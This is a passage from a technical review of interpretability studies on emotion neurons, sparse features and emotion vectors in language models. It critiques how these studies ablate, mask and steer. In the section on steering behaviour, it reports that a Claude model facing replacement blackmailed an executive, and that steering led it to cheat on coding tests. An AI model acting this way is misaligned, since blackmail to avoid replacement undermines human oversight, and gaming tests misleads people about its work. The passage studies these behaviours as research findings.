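A dose of +1 leaves the neuron alone, and a dose of −1 gives it the value from the matched text. Here is an invented neuron with an activation of 3.0 on an angry letter, 2.0 on a calm version of the letter, and 2.1 on average:

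| Replacement | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | +1 |
| Mean | 2.1 | −0.8 |
| Value from the calm letter | 2.0 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −5 |

Zeroing this neuron changes its activation by three times the difference between the two letters, to a value it has on neither. If the model then mislabels the angry letter, the reason may be the missing anger signal or the abnormal value. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that all later layers read from the same residual stream, so zeroing even an irrelevant component can give them unusual inputs. In the paper's experiments, maintaining performance required keeping more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

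Resampling uses realistic values, but the result depends on which text is drawn. If one text in six is angry, about one draw in six will put back an activation from an angry text. For an emotion neuron, using the value from a matched neutral text is probably best, because it removes only what differs between the two texts.

### Self-repair

When researchers remove part of a model, later parts often make up for some of the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention or feed-forward layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered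 it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss.

Earlier researchers had suspected that such backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath's team found backups in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't explain all of them.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the head's direct contribution to the score of the correct next token, minus the drop in that score when the head is ablated. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot from token to token. On some tokens it was larger than the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

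Some of the repair, possibly 30%, came from the rescaling step before the output, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its length. Removing a component usually shortens the stream, so dividing by its length leaves the other components larger. In one small model, zeroing a head in the last attention layer could raise the correct token's score even when the head had been raising that score. But rescaling multiplies all the scores by the same number, so it can't change which label scores highest or, by itself, raise a model's accuracy.

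Ahmad and colleagues argue that most self-repair happens without later neurons changing how they respond to their inputs. Suppose an anger neuron adds 5 to the score for "anger", and a later neuron always subtracts 40% of whatever the first one adds. Together they raise the score by 3. Zeroing the anger neuron therefore lowers the score by 3 instead of 5, because the later neuron also stops subtracting 2. The later neuron is following the same rule as before, even though the smaller drop makes it look as if it has compensated for the loss.

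They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one neuron accounted for 52.7% of the model's preference for the correct verdict. They varied the dose on this neuron and its equivalents in the other models, and measured the contributions of 81 later components (neurons and directions in the weights). For each component $r$, they fitted a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

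The slope $\gamma_r$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components. Of these, 52 had negative slopes, meaning that they counteract the main neuron, and 16 reinforced it. The fitted lines predicted doses left out of the fit quite well, which is evidence against a backup that switches on only after a failure, since that would bend the line. But the linear relationship holds only for doses between −1 and +1, and it comes from one task, in components chosen because their weights promote or suppress words about truth.

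Because of self-repair, switching off emotion neurons can lower accuracy only slightly even when those neurons contribute a lot. Lee and colleagues gave this explanation for their missing effects, and it is reasonable in principle, but self-repair is much less able to explain a rise in accuracy.

### Emotion and rhetoric neurons in Llama-3.1-8B

Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy went up for most emotions in their experiments. They used DailyDialogue, a collection of everyday conversations, to look for neurons for Ekman's six emotions, and four other datasets to look for neurons for metaphor, hyperbole, humour and sarcasm. They applied the entropy method and selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

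Their entropy formula differs from that of Lee and colleagues in one important way. It uses the firing rates themselves:

$$H_u = -\sum_e P_{u,e} \log P_{u,e}$$

The rates should first be divided by their sum, so that they become shares. The formula is the same in the preprint and in the version that appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026. Without the division, the score mostly measures how often a neuron fires, as three invented neurons show:

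| Firing rates | Entropy with shares | Entropy as printed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% on anger, 2% on each other emotion | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| 0.1% on every emotion | 1.79 | 0.04 |
| 99% on every emotion | 1.79 | 0.06 |

Only the first neuron is selective, but it gets the worst score of the three. Searching with the printed formula would return neurons that fire almost never or almost always. The code may include the missing step. The paper also gives no rule for assigning a low-entropy neuron to an emotion.

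The location of the neurons also suggests that the two studies did not find the same ones. Zheng and colleagues report that emotion neurons in the 8B model are rare in the first 25 layers and most common in the very last layers, while Lee and colleagues found them mainly in the middle layers of the same model. Neurons in the last few layers are the most likely to help produce a label.

Zheng and colleagues then masked the neurons for each label in three ways and measured the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

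| Masking | Happiness | Sadness | Anger | Fear | Surprise | Disgust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | +5.46 | +4.32 | +7.92 | +1.22 | −2.85 | +3.47 |
| Mean | +6.79 | −1.13 | +5.84 | +5.37 | −3.59 | +5.62 |
| Adaptive | −9.25 | −8.63 | −10.14 | −7.85 | −11.42 | −14.26 |
| Adaptive, other dataset | −7.31 | −6.83 | −10.25 | −6.37 | −12.39 | −11.65 |

Zeroing the "anger neurons" made the model nearly 8 points better at recognising anger. The results for rhetorical devices were similar. Zeroing raised accuracy for three of the four, including a gain of 10.67 points for humour, and adaptive masking lowered accuracy for all four.

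For the "mean" row, Zheng and colleagues replaced each selected neuron's activation with the average activation of the unselected neurons in the same layer. Mean ablation usually uses the neuron's own average over many texts. For a neuron that normally has an activation of 2.0 in a layer that averages 0.1, their method is nearly the same as zeroing it, which may be why the two rows look so alike.

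### Adaptive masking

Zheng and colleagues conclude that zeroing and mean substitution are unreliable, and they designed adaptive masking to replace them. It starts by choosing neurons again, with a different rule. For each neuron they compute

$$D_i = \frac{|A_{i,\text{target}} - A_{i,\text{non-target}}|}{A_{\text{all}}}$$

where the first two $A$s are its average activations on texts with and without the target emotion, and $A_{\text{all}}$ is the average over all texts. They take the top 10% of neurons. Read literally, this is about 45,900 neurons in the 8B model, compared with about 4,600 for the 1% cut. Because of the absolute value, the set also includes neurons that are *less* active on the target emotion.

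They then weaken each neuron instead of removing it:

$$n'_i = n_i \left(1 - \alpha \frac{A_i}{A_i^{\max}}\right)$$

If a neuron's average activation is a tenth of its maximum, $\alpha = 1$ lowers its activation by 10%. Finally, they check accuracy on a development set separate from the test data. If accuracy hasn't fallen, they raise $\alpha$ and the selection threshold and try again.

The procedure strengthens the mask until the model gets worse on the development set. Some drop there is almost guaranteed, whatever the neurons do, because weakening tens of thousands of neurons enough will damage any classifier. A drop on the test set then shows only that the damage carries over to new texts, as one would expect of most damage.

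Zheng and colleagues argue that zeroing makes other pathways take over, while a gentle reduction does not. They tuned the mask only on development data and used each test set once. The drops were almost as large on IEMOCAP, a separate collection of emotional dialogues, as on DailyDialogue, so the mask had not simply adapted to quirks of DailyDialogue.

The compensation argument fits poorly with what is known about self-repair. Both McGrath's team and Ahmad's found that the compensating response is roughly proportional to the change. If that also holds here, halving a neuron's activation should produce about half the damage and half the compensation, so the net effect would shrink but keep its sign. Compensation also averaged less than 100% in the later layers of Chinchilla, which would leave a smaller loss rather than a gain. They present no evidence for their explanation, though it could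 still be right, because zeroing a neuron may be too large a change for the response to stay proportional.

It is also impossible to tell whether the gentler masking or the new set of neurons reversed the results. Two further experiments, one weakening the original 1% of neurons and the other zeroing the new 10%, would separate these effects.

The most serious omission is a control that masks a random 10% of the neurons, runs the same feedback loop, and records the accuracy and the final $\alpha$. If the random mask also lowered accuracy by 10 points at a similar strength, the selected neurons would have no special effect. The paper also doesn't report what each mask did to the other five emotions, so a 10-point drop for anger could be part of a similar drop across all six.

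### Adding metaphor to emotion neurons

Zheng and colleagues also wanted to know whether rhetoric helps a model recognise emotion. They recorded the average activation of each metaphor neuron on metaphorical sentences and stored these averages. While the model read a text and labelled its emotion, they added a fraction of them to the emotion neurons:

$$a_i^{\text{joint}} = a_i + \omega\, \bar a_{i,\text{meta}}$$

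Here $i$ runs over the emotion neurons in a layer. But they describe storing averages only for the metaphor neurons, so the formula is defined only for neurons in both sets. They don't say how many neurons are in both, or what they added to the other emotion neurons.

They report that metaphor helped most with fear and that hyperbole helped with every emotion. Humour lowered accuracy for happiness and surprise, and sarcasm helped most with sadness. They explain that metaphors make emotions more concrete and that humour dilutes happiness. These explanations came after the results, and it would be as easy to explain opposite results, such as humour helping with happiness.

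A more basic difficulty is that $\bar a_{i,\text{meta}}$ is a constant, the same for every text whether or not the text contains a metaphor. Adding it therefore can't give the model any information about a particular text's rhetoric. It can only shift the emotion neurons up or down. If the experimenters raised the fear neurons whenever the text was fearful, "fear" would become a more likely answer, and accuracy on fear would rise for that reason alone. Adding constants of the same size from plain, literal sentences would show whether the gain depends on metaphor.

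### Damage to one emotion and to the others

Zhao, Schuller and Sisman included the missing controls in a study of speech. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* covers Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, which take audio clips as input and answer in text. The clips come from the IEMOCAP, MELD and MSP-Podcast datasets, each with five emotion categories, including neutral. Without any intervention, the models chose the right category 45–65% of the time.

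The prompt gives the five categories as a numbered list, and the model answers with a number. The researchers shuffled the numbers for every clip, so a neuron that only makes the model output "3" can't be mistaken for an anger neuron.

They recorded how often each neuron's gate signal was positive, using only clips that the model had labelled correctly, and compared four ways of selecting neurons for an emotion:

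- the firing rate on that emotion
- the entropy method, with proper normalisation
- the difference between the firing rate on that emotion and the average rate over all emotions (mean difference)
- the highest firing rate minus the second highest, credited to the emotion with the highest (margin)

The four invented neurons from the section on entropy show how much the last two differ from it:

| Neuron | Firing rates | Entropy | Mean difference | Margin |
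|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 on anger, 0.02 on each other emotion | 1.50 | 0.067 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.000005 on anger, 0 elsewhere | 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| C | 0.60 on anger, 0.50 on each other emotion | 1.79 | 0.083 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.10 on anger and on disgust, 0.01 on each other emotion | 1.26 | 0.060 | 0 |

The mean difference and the margin put C and A first and B, the entropy method's favourite, nearly last. The margin also rejects D.

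With each method, Zhao and colleagues zeroed the top 0.5% of neurons for one emotion and measured accuracy on clips of that emotion and on clips of the other four. They also zeroed random sets of the same size. These are the average changes in percentage points over the three datasets:

| Selection | Qwen, own emotion | Qwen, others | Kimi, own emotion | Kimi, others | Flamingo, own emotion | Flamingo, others |
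|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.32 | – | −0.51 | – | −0.13 | – |
| Firing rate | −7.62 | −7.33 | 0.27 | −0.55 | −34.62 | −35.30 |
| Entropy | 1.04 | 0.04 | −0.81 | −0.92 | −6.49 | −1.88 |
| Mean difference | −13.09 | 0.19 | −13.63 | −1.27 | −15.17 | −1.96 |
| Margin | −13.50 | 1.75 | −11.65 | 0.44 | −14.63 | 0.70 |

(Random sets have no emotion of their own, so there is only one figure for each model.)

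The firing-rate row shows why the comparison with other emotions matters. In Audio Flamingo 3, zeroing the neurons that fire most often on an emotion lowered the score on that emotion by 34.62 points and on the other emotions by 35.30 points, so the model had lost something it uses for every emotion. Without the second figure, the first would look like by far the most impressive result in the table.

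The entropy method, which Lee's team adapted for text, did little better than random selection in two of the three models. This adds to the evidence from language neurons that the method often selects neurons the model doesn't rely on, though it doesn't prove that the method fails on text.

The mean-difference and margin selections lowered scores on the emotion they were selected for by 12–15 points and on the others by at most 2. The small effect on other emotions is very hard to explain as general damage. It is stronger evidence against general damage than the random control, which is somewhat weak on its own because it uses only five random sets and doesn't match them for firing rate. Zhao and colleagues say that matching the sets by layer made no real difference in pilot tests.

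Zeroing more neurons increased the damage to the target emotion, but also to the others. Neurons selected on one dataset usually still affected the same emotion most in another dataset, though less reliably, and the neurons for neutral speech transferred worst. A modest number of clips per emotion was enough to identify the neurons.

Turning the same neurons up had the opposite effect, but a weaker one. Multiplying their gate signals by a factor above 1 raised accuracy on the target emotion by about 2–3 points and lowered it on the others by less than 1 point. The effect may be weaker partly because multiplying a signal that is close to zero changes it very little. Larger factors affected the target emotion more, but also affected other emotions somewhat. Turning up the neurons for all the emotions together, which doesn't require guessing the right answer, helped two of the models slightly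 and made Kimi-Audio worse.

The results show that the selected neurons matter more for one category of speech than for others, but not that they represent the emotion. Angry speech tends to be loud, so switching off a neuron for loudness could cause the same selective damage. So could switching off a neuron for angry words, because the speakers in these clips choose their words as well as their tone. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) applies the same interventions across languages. If neurons from English clips also mattered for anger in Chinese, that would rule out English vocabulary as the explanation, but not loudness.

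### Recognition or reluctance

Zeroing an emotion's neurons made Qwen better on the other emotions, by 1.75 points on average (see the margin row), a result Zhao and colleagues don't pursue. There are four other emotions and the test sets are balanced, so the model gained 7 correct answers elsewhere for every 13.5 it lost on the target, offsetting about half the loss. The gains offset 15% of the loss in Kimi-Audio and 19% in Audio Flamingo 3.

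This is what would happen if the masked model became reluctant to answer "anger". It would miss more angry clips, but it would also stop mislabelling some sad and neutral clips as angry. Psychologists separate a person's ability to detect something from their willingness to report it with a measure called $d'$:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Here is an invented case:

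| | Angry clips labelled "anger" | Other clips labelled "anger" | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before masking | 60% | 10% | 1.53 |
| After masking | 45% | 5% | 1.52 |

If switching neurons off lowered accuracy on anger by 15 points, but the model still distinguished angry clips from others as well as before, the neurons would be causally involved in answering "anger" but not in recognizing what anger sounds like. Emotion-neuron studies could settle this by reporting false alarms (other clips wrongly labeled "anger"), which they already have in their data.

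### A sufficient set of controls

Suppose a researcher zeroes a set of anger neurons and, separately, random neurons that match them. Accuracy falls by these amounts:

| Neurons zeroed | Anger | Other emotions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger neurons | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Matched random neurons | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The specific effect is the first difference minus the second:

$$(12 - 4) - (3 - 3) = 8$$

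Reporting only the 12 points would overstate the result, because 4 of them are damage that intervening on the anger neurons does to every emotion. Subtracting only the random neurons' effect on anger would leave 9 points, 1 of which is still this general damage.

The random row matters even if its two numbers are usually equal, because some emotions are easier to disrupt than others. If switching off random neurons had lowered the score by 7 points on anger and 3 on the other emotions, then 4 points of the apparent specificity would come from anger being easier to disrupt, and the specific effect would be the remaining 4.

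A matched random set should have the same number of neurons as the selected set, and its neurons should come from the same layers, fire about as often, and have activations and output weights of similar size. A neuron picked purely at random is often nearly inactive, so zeroing it changes little. The researcher should draw many matched sets, perhaps a hundred, and see how often one produces a difference of 8. If the researcher tunes the strength of the mask for the selected neurons, they should tune it the same way for the random sets.

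The number of test texts also matters. Suppose that, out of 200 angry texts, the masked model gets 32 wrong that the original model got right, and 8 right that the original got wrong. Accuracy drops by 12 points, with a standard error of about 3. On a test set of that size, the 1.22-point rise that Zheng and colleagues report for fear would be two or three texts.

These results show that the neurons matter for the category "anger", whatever cues the model uses to recognise it. To test whether they track anger or its vocabulary, the researcher has to repeat the whole table on texts without emotion words, such as Keeman's vignettes. If the specific effect is 8 on ordinary texts and 7 on the vignettes, emotion words can't explain much of it. If it falls to 1 on the vignettes, and the model could label them well before the ablation, the neurons probably detect words. Repeating the table on an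 unrelated task, such as identifying a text's topic, would show whether the neurons also serve other purposes.

### When steering only adds emotion words

Steering results can be more striking than ablation results because one can read them, but they can also mislead. For example, if a neuron's output weights promote the words "furious", "angry" and "rage", turning it up while the model describes the weather may lead the model to write about "a furious wind" and "angry clouds". A judge who looks for anger in the text will find it, even though the neuron has only made certain words more likely.

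Classification makes this problem worse because the answer can be a single word. When Zheng and colleagues turned up the neurons for an emotion, the model assigned more texts to that emotion. This happened for all six emotions, but it would also happen if the neurons promoted the emotions' names. Zhao and colleagues' shuffled numbers reduce the problem, since promoting the word "anger" does not directly promote "3". But the model still has to match its answer to the word in the list, so a neuron tied to the word might have an indirect effect.

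Open-ended replies, like those in the study by Wang and colleagues, allow a better test because the experimenter can block emotion words while the model writes. If the steered reply to a late delivery is still curt, blames the courier and refuses the apology, the neurons affect more than vocabulary. The experimenter can also raise the scores of the emotion words without changing any neurons. If the judge finds the emotion in these replies as often as in steered ones, its verdict is not evidence that the neurons represent a concept.

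Even successful steering shows only what a neuron *can* do. The experimenter may raise its activation to a level it never reaches on real text, and later layers may then respond in ways that play no part in how the model normally handles anger.

### Pathways that the model does not normally use

The same can happen with activations copied from real text. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when a patch changes only one direction in a layer's activations. The simplest case involves two numbers. The first is 1 on angry text and 0 on calm text, but it is disconnected, meaning nothing later in the model depends on it. The second is dormant, meaning it is always 0 but would make the model answer "anger" if it rose.

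Now an experimenter patches the diagonal direction that mixes the two, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The angry text has activations $(1, 0)$, which project onto $v$ with a length of $1/\sqrt{2}$. The calm text has activations $(0, 0)$ and a projection of 0. Copying the projection from the angry text into the calm one gives

$$(0, 0) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0.5,\ 0.5)$$

The dormant number has risen to 0.5, a value it never has on real text, and the model answers "anger". The model uses neither number to recognise anger, but the direction seems to be its representation of anger because it separates angry from calm text and changes the answer in the right way.

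Copying both numbers would have exposed the problem, because the calm text would have $(1, 0)$, the dormant number would stay at 0, and the answer would not change. Makelov and colleagues found a real example in GPT-2 Small, in a task where the model must work out which of two people received something. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching a single direction in one feed-forward layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while the figure for patching the whole layer was −8%.

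A mismatch of this kind suggests a problem but doesn't prove one. Makelov and colleagues also found that patching a direction the model does seem to use had a larger effect than patching everything at that point. Wu and colleagues replied that suspicious effects of this kind can still be meaningful.

Keeman copied whole vectors from one text to another, so this illusion does not affect his results. A patch to a single neuron can't mix a disconnected number with a dormant one either. But Makelov and colleagues also describe the illusion as two parts whose effects normally cancel, and that can happen with neurons. If neuron P adds 1 to the score for "anger" on every angry text and neuron Q subtracts 1, the pair contributes nothing, and ablating both would leave the score unchanged. Ablating P alone still lowers the score by 1, so a researcher who tests one neuron at a time would report that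 the model relies on P to recognise anger.

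## Whether the single neuron is the right unit

If two neurons can cancel each other out, testing them one at a time gives a misleading picture of both. A model could also spread its representation of anger over thousands of neurons, each of which helps to represent other things too, in which case it would be wrong to label any single neuron "anger". This worry has led many researchers to study directions or the features of sparse autoencoders instead.

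### Superposition

Text involves far more concepts than a layer has neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents them by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. In *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, Shou and Guan (2026) describe the result as many unrelated concepts packed into fewer neurons, which makes the neurons polysemantic.

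Suppose a layer had only two neurons and had to represent anger, traffic and computer code. It could use three directions spread evenly around a circle, with anger at (0.87, 0.5), traffic at (−0.87, 0.5) and code at (0, −1). A text that involves two of the concepts would be represented by the sum of their directions.

| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Projection on the anger direction |
|---|---|---|---|
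| Angry | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Calm, about traffic | −0.87 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Calm, about code | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Angry, about traffic | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Neuron 2 has the same activation on the angry text and on the calm text about traffic, and neuron 1 does not activate on the angry complaint about traffic, so neither should be called an "anger neuron". The projection on the anger direction, however, is positive for both angry texts and negative for the other two.

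Because the directions overlap, the anger reading falls from 1 to 0.5 when traffic is also present. Overlap therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together. Anger's correlates often occur with it, so if their directions overlap with anger's, they will often disturb the reading.

Real layers have more dimensions. The residual stream of Google's Gemma 2 27B has 4,608 numbers per token, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.015, positive or negative ($1/\sqrt{4608}$). A model can therefore store many more than 4,608 concepts with little interference between any two.

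A concept can also be easy to read from a layer even if each neuron in it is nearly useless as a detector. Suppose 1,000 neurons are each slightly more active on angry texts, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and otherwise fluctuate independently. One such neuron has an AUROC of 0.53, barely above guessing. Adding up all 1,000 activations makes the difference between angry and other texts 1,000 times larger, but the standard deviation only 32 times larger ($\sqrt{1000}$). The difference is then 3.2 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.99.

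If a model's whole representation of anger were spread across 1,000 neurons, none of them selective for anger, a search for selective neurons would miss them all, and ablating any one would change almost nothing. If a search does find a neuron, the model may also use it for legal language, so ablating it would also damage the model's reading of contracts. The model may still use that neuron when it handles anger, but the neuron is not specific to anger.

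Shared neurons aren't always a sign of superposition, though. Lee and colleagues found that anger and disgust share many neurons, but these emotions are related. A neuron for unpleasantness would be active for both without representing two unrelated concepts.

### Directions and sparse features

Wang and colleagues computed directions by subtracting averages. This method is quick, but it produces a direction for any two sets of texts, even tweets from odd and even days of the month. The existence of a direction for anger is therefore not evidence that the model represents anger. That evidence has to come from testing the direction on new text.

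A sparse autoencoder produces its directions without emotion labels. In the classic design, an encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of feature activations $z$, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat x = W_d z + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises $\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$, where the first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and the second pushes most features to zero. Each feature has its own direction in $W_d$, and researchers hope that each feature represents one concept.

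Researchers choose how many features this dictionary contains. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) used dictionaries of 32,768 and 131,072 features for Llama-3-8B, 8 and 32 times the number of dimensions in the model's residual stream. It built "emotion spaces" from the features and reports that they predict how people perceive emotion in several languages and can steer the emotional tone of the model's text. Features that respond to emotion words in any language could explain the cross-language result, though English vocabulary alone hardly could.

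### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's study of emotion directions is the most extensive. Sofroniew and colleagues compiled 171 words for emotion concepts, such as "happy", "afraid", "brooding" and "proud". They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each emotion, then fed the stories back to the model and recorded its activations.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* repeats the procedure and describes its steps. The researchers used 12 stories for each combination of 100 topics and 171 emotions, 205,200 in all. For each story, they averaged the residual stream from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average across all 171 emotions. Using the same topics for every emotion controls for subject matter.

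The raw vectors still responded to things unrelated to emotion. To remove this material, Anthropic's researchers ran the model on emotionally neutral conversations between a person and an AI assistant, and computed the principal components of its activations, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. They took enough of these components, $u_1, u_2, \ldots$, to explain half the variance and projected them out of each emotion vector:

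$$v' = v - \sum_k (v \cdot u_k)\,u_k$$

This clean-up removes what makes neutral conversations differ from one another, such as their subject or who is speaking. It may not remove a correlate of emotion that those conversations lack. Nobody in them swears, pleads or faces ruin, so the directions for fierce vocabulary and high stakes are unlikely to be among the top components. Emotion vectors could therefore still contain both after the clean-up.

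Khan and colleagues tried the same clean-up on their emotion directions in Qwen. The cleaned directions separated emotions better, but the clean-up didn't consistently help a probe for positive and negative sentiment. They also steered the models along a valence direction, the average of the positive emotions minus the average of the negative ones. The raw version changed the models' answers less than the strongest of 50 random directions did, while the cleaned version changed them more.

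### Tests without the name of the emotion

The stories did not contain the name of their emotion, but other words in them could still indicate it. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore tested the vectors on prompts in which a user says they have taken a dose of Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for advice. The prompts differ only in the number that gives the dose. As the dose rises to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector becomes more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector becomes less active.

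A detector of fear words, topic, style or narrative detail would not do this, because the prompts contain the same words apart from the number. This test is therefore much stricter than any that researchers have run on emotion neurons. But the vector might track danger instead of fear. A climber who cheerfully describes a ropeless ascent is in danger but isn't afraid, while a frightened passenger on a safe flight is afraid but isn't in danger. Testing the vector on texts like these would help to separate the two.

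The vectors also activate while the model is working on tasks. When a user asked for a review of "the contract I attached" but had attached nothing, the "surprised" vector spiked as the model detected that the contract was missing. The "angry" vector was active while the model reasoned about a request to increase engagement among young, poor users who spend heavily. These examples make it less likely that the vectors are just responding to emotion words, but they are illustrations, not controlled tests. Comparing the engagement request with a matched one, such as a request about wealthy business customers, would show how much of the "angry" vector's response depends on the harm.

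Anthropic's caution about stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion still applies. A vector built from stories in which angry people slam doors might not respond to a colleague who shows anger by not replying. The dose test shows that one vector responds to one kind of implicit case, but it doesn't measure how many kinds the vectors miss.

### Steering preferences and behaviour

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the vectors influence the model. They had it choose between pairs of 64 activities, ranging from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping to defraud elderly people. The model tended to prefer activities that activated the vectors for positive emotions. Steering with such a vector while the model read an option made it more likely to choose that option. The pattern follows valence, so it doesn't show that the model distinguishes, say, joy from contentment.

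In one behavioural test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had discovered that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it used blackmail 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Valence alone can't explain the results, because reducing the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, although nervousness is as negative as desperation. Moderate amounts of the "angry" vector increased blackmail too, but with large amounts the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage.

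In another experiment, the model had to write code that met impossible requirements. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt, and adding more of it led the model to cheat more often by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. In some cases the model's written reasoning showed no sign of emotion.

That is useful evidence against the previous section's suggestion that steering merely makes emotion words more likely. If the "desperate" vector only promoted words like "desperate" and "urgent", we would expect to see them in the text. The evidence that the vector represents desperation is weaker. People in stories about desperation are usually short of time, out of options and facing a loss, and a vector for "out of options" might produce just as much cheating. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* makes this kind of objection to the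 whole set of vectors.

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for "patterns of expression and behavior modeled after human emotions" that are driven by abstract representations of emotion concepts. They say their findings do not show whether a model has subjective experiences, or that it has emotions the way a human does. They also advise against taking a model's emotional statements at face value. The representations are mostly local, meaning they reflect the emotion most relevant to the text the model is reading or writing at that point. When Claude writes a story, for example, they may follow a character's emotions and then return to Claude's own part in the conversation.

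### Replications in open models

Several researchers have since looked for emotion vectors in models whose weights are public. Most compare the arrangement of the vectors with human ratings. In Claude, the main axis of variation among the vectors correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of valence. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* found 0.72 in Gemma 2 27B, a model not trained as an assistant. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports 0.76 for Apertus-8B and 0.83 for Gemma-4-E4B, although these are the highest values it found for each model.

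So the arrangement is not peculiar to Claude. But it is weak evidence on whether the vectors represent emotions or vocabulary, because vectors for vocabulary would be arranged similarly. The Gemma 2 replication measured this by building vectors from the model's initial token vectors, before any layer has combined the words. Similar emotions were already close together, and the correlation with valence was already 0.48. The correlation with human ratings of arousal rose from 0.18 in the initial vectors to 0.67 two thirds of the way through the model, so the layers seem to contribute more to arousal than to valence. Even so, the replication does not count arousal as replicated, since the axis appeared only in later layers and with the full set of 171 emotions.

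The vectors' activity in ordinary documents suggests that they do more than detect emotion words. When a document contained the emotion's name, the vector was most active on that word only 6.1% of the time, whereas a simple word detector should peak there far more often. The result is not decisive, because attention carries information from a word to later tokens, and about half of the vectors peaked on tokens with no relevant meaning.

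The vectors also depend on implementation choices unrelated to the model. The replication cites work by Jeong in which differences in implementation reduced agreement between studies to a correlation of 0.02–0.03. According to the replication's summary, *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models* (Maheswaran and Desarkar, 2026) reports an emotion representation in later layers that is consistent across datasets. These results are compatible if the model has a stable representation that a careless procedure can miss.

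Steering a model away from positive emotions makes it less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear) but also harsher. *The Geometry of Yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks whether vectors such as "happy" and "loving" contain a people-pleasing component that causes the sycophancy. If so, the sycophancy attributed to these emotions would come from something correlated with them.

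### Where a model infers an emotion

The studies disagree about where in a model the emotion appears, and the disagreement is partly about correlates. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, studied how models infer a person's emotion from text. They report that the relevant representations occupy specific regions in models of several families and sizes. These regions are mainly in the middle layers, where attention plays the largest part.

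Tak and colleagues then drew on appraisal theory and steered the models' representations of how a person evaluates an event. To steer one appraisal without shifting another, they projected out the overlap between the appraisals' directions. This controls for other appraisals, but it doesn't remove the effect of emotion words or topics.

*From Syntax to Emotion* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026) gives a different account of the middle layers. The researchers ran three Gemma and Llama models on 9,870 texts in which people had labelled their own emotions, adding "the emotion implied is:" to the end of each text. They recorded which sparse-autoencoder features were most active at that colon and grouped them by their published descriptions. Features for punctuation, grammar and formatting appeared in the earliest layers, followed by features for subjects and events, and then emotion features.

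They conclude that a probe that detects emotion in the middle layers is probably using concepts that correlate with emotion. A probe for sadness, for example, might use features for funerals and hospitals. This is plausible, but their "emotion" category consists of features for emotional expressions and explicit emotion terms. At the colon, the model is about to output an emotion word, so some of the late features may promote that word, like the naming-gates that Presa and Oliveira describe, and the model may have computed the emotion earlier. On an appraisal view, a middle-layer feature for betrayal or unfairness could be part of that computation.

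### Sparse features and the overlap between anger and disgust

Shu and colleagues also zeroed features one at a time and measured the change in the model's score for each emotion. They kept the most influential features, 105 for Gemma-2-2B and 92 for Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma-2-2B, 28 of the 105 were in the early and middle layers, and most of those 28 affected more than four emotions. Many of the features in the late layers were specific to one emotion, but disgust had only two specific features with a large effect.

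When the researchers used the disgust features to change the model's answer, the model often answered "anger". Lee and colleagues had found the same overlap among neurons, so switching to sparse features did not remove it. Shu and colleagues point out that people who report disgust may also be angry. If so, the overlap is in the texts, and no choice of unit would remove it.

A later version of the paper, retitled *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, compares sparse features directly with emotion vectors. The researchers learned a multiplier for each selected feature, about 251 per model, to improve emotion recognition. These are the F1 scores, averaged over six emotions and seven models:

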